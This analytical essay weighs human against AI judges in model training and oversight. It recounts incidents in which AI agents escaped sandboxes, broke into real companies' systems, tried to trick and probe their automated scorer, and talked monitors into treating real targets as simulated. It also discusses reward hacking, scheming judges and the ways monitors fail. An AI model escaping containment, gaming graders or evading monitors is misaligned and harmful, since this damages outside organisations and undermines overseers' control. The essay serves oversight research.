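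A weaker judge can still be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that specialized in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where they and the smaller models made different mistakes. Unlike the opponents in Engels's games, the larger models weren't trying to fool the smaller ones, so this is evidence only about honest errors.

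*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) brings this closer to real training. A weaker AI judge sees a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it, then decides the reward. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models produced answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics. A company that relied only on AI for oversight would be counting on critics to improve at least as fast as answers become harder to criticize.

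### Could varied AI judges supply the independence?

If the reason to keep people in oversight is that they make different mistakes, a company might get the same benefit more cheaply from a varied group of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people.

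The nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93. Two advanced voting methods recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy on any of four datasets. A third, which weighted the judges to offset their shared errors, recovered 20.6% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

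Groups of people did better, with ten human answers worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but the comparison is biased toward people. The answer key came from a human majority, so nine models that shared a defensible but unpopular reading would all be marked wrong. Kohli also drew the ten answers from everyone's pooled responses, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The October study allows a fairer comparison, and people had only a slight advantage there. Two models had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the pair worth 1.25 independent judges, while a person and a model had a correlation of 0.41, which makes that pair worth 1.42.

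Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising at first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. On the safety dataset, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%.

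Some of that gain comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted a tie as a wrong answer, and six judges can tie while eleven can't. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3% on RewardBench, better than all eleven together.

The effective number is misleading here because noise raises it. Adding a coin flip to those three models would lower the average correlation from 0.56 to 0.28 and raise the effective number from 1.4 to 2.2, although a coin flip carries no information about the right answer. People's low correlation with AI on some of the October datasets may likewise have come largely from guessing. A company needs a second judge that is often right where the first is wrong, and a way to tell when that is the case.

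Nobody has ruled out building an AI judge like that. Kohli suggests models with different architectures or specialist training, as well as panels that include people, but leaves open whether any of them would work. Halving the average correlation in the nine-judge panel would raise its effective number of judges from 2.2 to 3.5. In the October study, people corrected more of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors than Gemini did, but Gemini is a general-purpose model that nobody had chosen for being different from Sonnet. A fairer test would compare people with an AI judge trained specifically on the kinds of mistakes Sonnet makes, with the same budget for each.

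## The 2026 break-ins by AI models, and whether better judges would have helped

An AI judge may share blind spots with the model it checks. Jain told Bloomberg he thinks a model is less likely to learn "to evade these holes" if developers involve a person from the beginning. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and those incidents give some idea of whether he is right.

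### From a judge's mistake to a model's habit

Jain's claim depends on a chain of events in which a judge misses bad behavior during training, the training rewards that behavior, and the model repeats it in use. Adding a person helps only if that person catches enough of the bad behavior during training to change what the model learns.

An invented example shows how much a second judge could matter. Suppose that a model writes 100 answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developers train the model on the winner. One answer in 100 is a cheat that fools the judge and outscores every honest answer. The chance that a cheat wins is the chance that the 100 answers include at least one:

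$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Now add a second judge that independently catches 60% of the cheats. Only 0.4% of answers get past both judges, so the chance falls to

$$1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 33\%$$

If the second judge has the same blind spots as the first, the chance stays at 63%, however accurate that judge is on everything else.

The second judge could read the answers in the order the first judge ranked them and stop at the first one it approved, so it wouldn't need to read all 100. If it never rejected an honest answer, it would read fewer than two answers per prompt on average, so a person could do the job for at least some of the training.

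But people may catch fewer than 60% of cheats. The committees in the October study caught about 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistakes on their own and 21% when given its listed answers. Those were ordinary mistakes, not cheats, but at those rates a cheat would still win 47% and 55% of the time, respectively. A longer search also weakens the protection. With 1,000 answers per prompt, a cheat would win 98% of the time even if a second judge caught 60% of cheats, and that judge would have to catch 96% to bring the win rate back down to 33%.

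OpenAI found the first two parts of the chain in its own training records. Its technical report on the July incident describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received the reward. A grader that looks only at the finished program can't tell a perfect copy from honest work, but a judge that also read the agent's steps might have caught the copying. In one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the incident, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on.

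The best evidence for the last part comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other organizations' systems to get a better score, even after describing those systems as real. The model they started from never attacked them. The trained model also behaved well when there was no obvious grader, so a judge that saw only its ordinary behavior would probably have approved it.

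Learning to cheat in training doesn't always lead to wider misbehavior. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open models on tasks that allowed cheating and found no sign of a malicious persona, although their tasks were probably less realistic than Anthropic's. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a model that learned to cheat also began to sabotage research. When the researchers described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior went away. If that works in large training runs, developers could prevent the wider misbehavior without a better judge.

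### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents used a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages, and found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for ways to pass the test without doing it as intended.

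The test was part of the problem, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to this test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the software store crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the store. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

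Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and more than three weeks after staff had let the run continue. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

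OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers worked at the company for six days in total. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to reject the resulting answers. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer and disguise their cheating. Some deliberately ended their own runs to learn how the scorer worked.

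The agents worked on fooling the machine and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is only weak support for Jain, because no person was scoring their answers, so they had little to gain by fooling one. If a person had been part of the judge, the agents would have had a reason to look for that person's weaknesses too.

### Anthropic's four break-ins and other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three break-ins by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August, while gathering records for an outside review,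 Anthropic found a fourth break-in that had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

All four break-ins happened in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise it could no longer complete. A fault in the test software kept it running, and it then entered a stranger's system.

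At first Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that everything they saw was part of a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

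Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no clear one. Mild forms of this biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0% near the end. If training had rewarded the habit, the share should have risen, so the causal explanation that fits OpenAI's model doesn't obviously fit Mythos 5.

A human decision probably did contribute to the break-ins. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. People did compare the two versions, but they favored the less safe one because they were judging usefulness.

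Open connections don't explain every incident. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, some on US government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around limits on what they could reach. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins and their effects minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description (quoted in IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*,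 2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

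### Where a better judge could have acted

No judge would have closed the open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises or fixed the flaw in OpenAI's software store. Those were security failures, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. A better judge of answers would not have made the impossible tasks solvable either, though someone checking the tasks beforehand could have removed them.

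Monitoring is a more promising use for a judge. Anthropic tested whether two of its existing AI monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. One monitor blocks dangerous actions before they happen, and the other reviews records afterwards.

| Model | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
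| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The later review failed on Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the target was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, the share it flagged rose from 1% to about 50%. Human raters had shown the same weakness in the fact-checking experiment. But hiding the reasoning can't be a general rule, because with the internal research model, the reasoning gave the monitor its only grounds to object. A sensible design would use two AI judgments of each record, one with the reasoning and one without, and treat a disagreement as a warning, which could be done without humans.

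Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to, that this was no longer an exercise. This is the best point in Jain's favor, since the AI monitor missed this. But Anthropic's own staff later said they had given too much weight to the model's account of what it believed, even though they knew the attack was real. A person watching live would have had to work that out from the record.

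People also dismissed correct warnings, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes rejected the flags as false alarms, which left the tasks in training for longer. The reviewers had a hard job because the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. Sending doubtful cases to a person, as Sampura's routers would, doesn't help if the person wrongly overrules the machine. Sampura could usefully study what reviewers need to see before they dismiss an alarm, which its experiments have not tested.

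In any case, there are too many records for people to review most of them. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Both companies have since turned mainly to more AI monitoring, with people on call to respond. OpenAI expects that its current system, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in its own incidents. Some of this is hindsight, because a company that designs a monitor after an incident knows what to look for. Still, once somebody ran OpenAI's AI reviews, they found the cheating in its training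 records. In most of these cases, inaccurate judges were a smaller problem than judges that were not switched on or alarms that nobody acted on.

Jain's argument is strongest for training. A judge that catches cheating early can keep the model from learning to cheat at all, while a monitor may stop one attack. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding many caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. It rolled training back three days, changed the tasks and resumed. The episode also shows how a model might adapt to a human judge, who may well mistake a long list of caveats for honesty.

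### What a test would look like

No published study seems to have shown that a human–AI judge changes how a trained model behaves. None of the three experiments behind Sampura trained a model on its judges' verdicts, so for now Jain's claim about evasion is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

Researchers could test this by adapting Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed tasks, training one copy of the model with an AI judge and another with a human–AI judge. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. If the AI judge left that rate unchanged and adding people halved it, about 90 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulated runs are fairly cheap, but two copies of a model can turn out differently by chance, so researchers would have to repeat the training several times with each judge. Both judges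 should have the same budget.

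## The dispute over whether human judgment stays necessary

If that experiment were run and adding people to the judge made no difference to the trained model, some arguments for keeping people involved would still hold, because they don't depend on people judging more accurately than AI. Jain and colleagues offer one based on human values and another based on trust. Another argument, based on legitimacy, concerns who has the right to decide.

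### What people want

Jain and colleagues argue that good behavior in an AI depends partly on what people want, so people are right by definition on some questions. They add that human values keep changing. An AI might become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but they think it is unlikely to do so in completely new ones without asking people. They conclude that people will probably have to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values.

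An assistant might gain a feature that lets it speak in the voice of a user's dead husband. At first, nobody would know how many widows would welcome the feature and later regret it, and any verdict from a judge trained on older conversations would be a guess.

The claim that people are right by definition applies only to the person whose wishes are in question, not to raters a company hires. When Shi and colleagues asked raters which reply someone else had preferred in an emotional conversation, the raters did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

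The wording of the claim also changed, from saying that people are right by definition on questions defined by human *values* in the December 2024 summary to questions defined by human *preferences* in the 2025 paper. The newer version is easier to defend, since people usually know what they prefer, but it is further from showing what good behavior is. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They would align an AI with standards suited to its social role. This would still require people, but those affected would negotiate the standards instead of saying which answer they like.

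Values clearly change, but that doesn't determine how often people need to be asked about them. A yearly survey might be enough to track attitudes to privacy but far too slow for a feature that reached millions of users last month. AI systems may also change what people want, so a user who says he is content with his companion app may be reporting the app's influence as well as his values.

Experiments like Sampura's can't test the argument where it matters most because they need reliable reference answers. Jain and colleagues say there may already be no good way to get such answers for moral questions.

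### The exchange between Steiner and Bridgers

The prediction that AI will have to keep asking humans drew the most detailed criticism. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues posted their summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on how AI could learn human values, replied that he disagreed in several ways.

He first objected that people's answers vary with context and need interpretation, so they don't give direct access to an underlying truth. Someone may even give an answer and then, when asked about it, reject it in favor of the answer that another process, perhaps an AI, would give. If people were always right by definition, this person would be right both times, which is a contradiction.

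Steiner also expected AI to become smart enough to predict how people will behave in new situations. That would help if moral questions could be reduced, in a philosophically satisfying way, to questions about human behavior. But it would undermine any safety plan that relies on the AI's ignorance, since an AI that consults people only because it is unsure what they want has no reason to consult them once it can predict their answers.

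Bridgers, whose background is in cognitive science, answered for the team. She agreed that people can be wrong about their own values when they are rushed, badly chosen or poorly motivated. But she argued that if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this and suggested saying that people are the source of information about human values. Steiner accepted that wording, but the 2025 paper kept the phrase "definitionally more accurate".

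They disagreed about what to do next. Bridgers wanted better ways of asking, such as deliberation among people from different cultures, with AI helping them find common ground and see the consequences of what they said. Steiner thought this would fail as the main plan. He argued that people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and that their conclusions shift with what they happen to have read or how someone frames an argument. Some people also regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human and wouldn't want a procedure that removed them. Steiner wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

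Steiner then argued against her proposal that people should have the final say over an AI's principles. He reasoned that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. He thought this would even be safer, because an AI can manipulate real people more easily than a check built into its own decision-making.

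The last reply, from Bridgers and colleagues, asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned such a notion of values and that its predictions were accurate. Somebody would have to compare the predictions with what people really think. If the AI passed this test, people could do less but could not stop entirely, because values change and systems drift. An AI that detected that it was being tested might also behave differently afterwards.

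Some arithmetic supports Bridgers's question. If an AI correctly predicts a committee's verdict on 1,000 proposals in a row, its testers can be 95% confident that its error rate on proposals of that kind is below about 0.3%. But if the AI then searches a million proposals for the one with the highest predicted approval, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 wrong predictions, probably including some approvals of proposals that the real committee would refuse. The search could easily settle on one of those, which would be a case of reward hacking where the predicted verdict is the reward.

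Steiner himself gives a similar warning in a discussion below *Goodhart*, the essay that closes his series. He writes that he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in strange situations, least of all ones chosen to make them go wrong, and that he would want an AI to avoid such situations. In the essay itself, he argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI to find. Several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same facts, and he thinks an AI should choose between them partly by learning how people want to be understood. He lists the kind of human feedback this would need as an unsolved problem.

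Steiner and Bridgers both accepted that information about human values has to come from humans. They disagreed about whether a real committee has to meet once an AI can predict what it would decide, and about whether having real people in control makes manipulation harder or easier. On present evidence Bridgers has the better case, because nobody has shown that an AI can predict considered human judgment about new situations well enough to replace it. Her case would weaken if someone showed this.

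### Guarding against a dishonest judge

The argument from trust is that an AI judge capable of accurate ratings could still deliberately give false ones. Jain and colleagues warn that as AI systems improve, they may learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. Such a judge could score perfectly on every test and then approve a dangerous model. Jain and colleagues recommend not fully trusting AI judges until people can monitor them better.

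People can scheme and sabotage too. Jain and colleagues reply that societies have far more experience deciding when to trust people with important decisions and guarding against those who are untrustworthy. A bank, for example, can require two employees to approve a large transfer, make staff take holidays so that someone else sees their accounts, and prosecute a thief. Nobody has comparable experience with AI judges. Copies of one model may all share the same hidden aim, and the threat of prison does not deter them.

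This comparison works for employees whom a company knows and can hold responsible. It works less well for anonymous raters who spend an hour on a website, and hardly at all if they paste the question into a chatbot and copy its answer. A company that wants raters it can trust would have to give them contracts, training and supervision, which cost more than $15 an hour.

Instead of relying on human judges, a company could check a new AI with an older, weaker one that is probably incapable of elaborate deception. The older model would miss whatever it doesn't understand, but tired people would miss things too. The argument from trust therefore supports any check that a scheming model can't control, including human judges.

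### Who has the right to decide

Legitimacy came up only briefly in the exchange, when Bridgers said her team was hesitant about "AI paternalism", in which an AI is assumed to know best and human disagreement is ignored. She allowed that such paternalism might be appropriate for safety in some settings.

One objection to Steiner's proposal holds even if the prediction is always correct. A predicted committee might reach exactly the same verdict as the real one and still lack its authority. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll would not make an election unnecessary, because voters authorize a government and can remove it, and a poll does neither.

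But a committee doesn't gain authority just because its members are people. Raters whom an AI company recruits online have no mandate from the public, and their majority vote has little more authority over anyone than a model's answer does. People could also choose to authorize an AI judge, much as they authorize officials, and keep the power to dismiss it. Legitimacy then requires that people actually decide to appoint the judge and can actually remove it, but not that a person decide every case.

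Jain and colleagues see "little rationale" for keeping people in most decision-making loops if AI alone consistently outperforms human–AI teams, which they call the default trajectory. This is plausible as a prediction about companies, since a business that pays for reviewers who make its results worse will probably stop paying them.

As a claim about what reasons exist, it is much too strong. The same passage of their own paper lists preventing human disempowerment, increasing human agency and delaying mass job losses among the purposes of complementarity, and each of these would be a reason to keep people in a decision even if the AI did better alone. The arguments from values and trust would also apply, since a good test score doesn't prove that a judge is honest or that the test measures what people want.

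Requiring human review for the sake of legitimacy can make decisions less accurate, though. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 claims for a welfare benefit, and requiring an official to review every decision raises this to 30. Ten more people then lose money they were owed. Now suppose the AI decides alone, but anyone refused can appeal to an official. If 15 of the 20 appeal and the official corrects 10 of those cases without making new mistakes, only 10 wrong refusals remain. For decisions like these, a right of appeal may serve legitimacy better than universal review, and officials review only the cases where somebody has a reason to think the AI was wrong.

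### Three roles for people

These arguments support different roles for people, who can judge single outputs, write the rules that AI judges apply, or audit the AI judges. According to Jain and colleagues, developers who train models entirely with AI raters may still use human input to train those raters and human judgments to evaluate them, as they do today. People also still have to write any constitution that guides the AI.

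| | Judging single outputs | Writing the rules | Auditing AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Useful in new situations | Strong support | Shows whether judges apply the rules as people meant them |
| Trust | Useful on cases the AI can't predict | Little support, since a dishonest judge can ignore the rules | Strong support |
| Legitimacy | Mainly where someone deserves a hearing | Strong support, if the writers have a mandate | Strong support, if the auditors are independent |

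Sampura's first stage, which aims for better judges of single outputs, has the least support in this table because the case for it rests mostly on accuracy, where the evidence is weakest. Arguments about values and legitimacy give better support to the later work on specifications, though people with more standing than paid raters will need to write the specifications.

Auditing is much cheaper than judging everything. If a dishonest judge gives a false verdict on a share $f$ of cases, and auditors recognize a share $d$ of the false verdicts they see, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases expose at least one is

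$$1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

If one verdict in 1,000 is false and auditors recognize every false verdict they see, they need to review about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognize only 37%, the rate at which committees in the October study caught Sonnet's mistakes, they need to review about 8,100. With three people spending three minutes each on every case, the larger review would take about 1,200 hours of work, which a large AI company could easily afford.

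A judge that cheats only when it matters is hard to catch. If it gives one false verdict in a million, the same auditors would need to check about 8.1 million cases. Random sampling is therefore impractical, and they would have to concentrate on the decisions that could do the most damage. The judge must also be unable to predict which cases they will check.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, used fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to study how people oversee AI agents. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it as it works. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control, which tries to prevent failures before or during operation, and oversight, which includes policy, governance and review afterwards. An audit can reveal that a judge approved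 sabotage, but it can't undo the sabotage, so someone still needs the power to stop the system.

### Article 14 and the rubber stamp

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

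None of this applies yet. The law firm COBALT reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation moved the start date for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the start date is now 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

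Article 14 also doesn't require an AI company to include people in the judge that trains its chatbot. It concerns high-risk systems in use, whereas Bridgers said her argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring. The law supports Sampura's case only by analogy, or when a company wants to use a human–AI judge to supervise a system in one of the covered fields.

Jain and colleagues say that effective oversight under Article 14 requires complementarity, which is doubtful if complementarity means that the human and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 10 of them serious, and each serious mistake does as much harm as 50 minor ones. A reviewer who stops five serious mistakes but adds 30 minor ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 87.5%, yet cuts the total harm by more than a third. The article's purpose is to reduce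 risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so this reviewer could serve that purpose without achieving complementarity.

A more serious objection is that the reviewer may not stop anything. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the machine has already made can provide only the appearance of oversight. They cite Koulu's concern that this kind of review could become an "empty procedural shell". *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" so vague that it is practically meaningless, because it requires only some human input at some level.

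A heavy workload makes this worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. It also recounts an experiment by Green and Chen in which people read a pretrial case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The raters who over-relied on AI in Sampura's experiments had at least been asked to think about each item, whereas an official with 200 approvals to make in a day has under two and a half minutes for each.

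*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) goes further, arguing that police forces can get the promised savings from general-purpose AI only by relaxing oversight. When a narrow tool produces a risk score, an officer can ask whether it makes sense given everything else about the case. A general-purpose AI does the analysis the officer would otherwise do, so checking it properly means doing the work again. This argument is convincing for a summary of a 400-page file, because nobody can see what the summary left out without reading the file, but less so for a claim with a page reference, which an officer can check in a minute.

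A company or regulator could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, as OpenAI did with bugs in code. This would be far more informative than the reviewers' approval rate, since approving 99% of decisions is reasonable if 99% are right. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Manheim and Homewood point out that the law leaves standards bodies to define what meaningful oversight requires.
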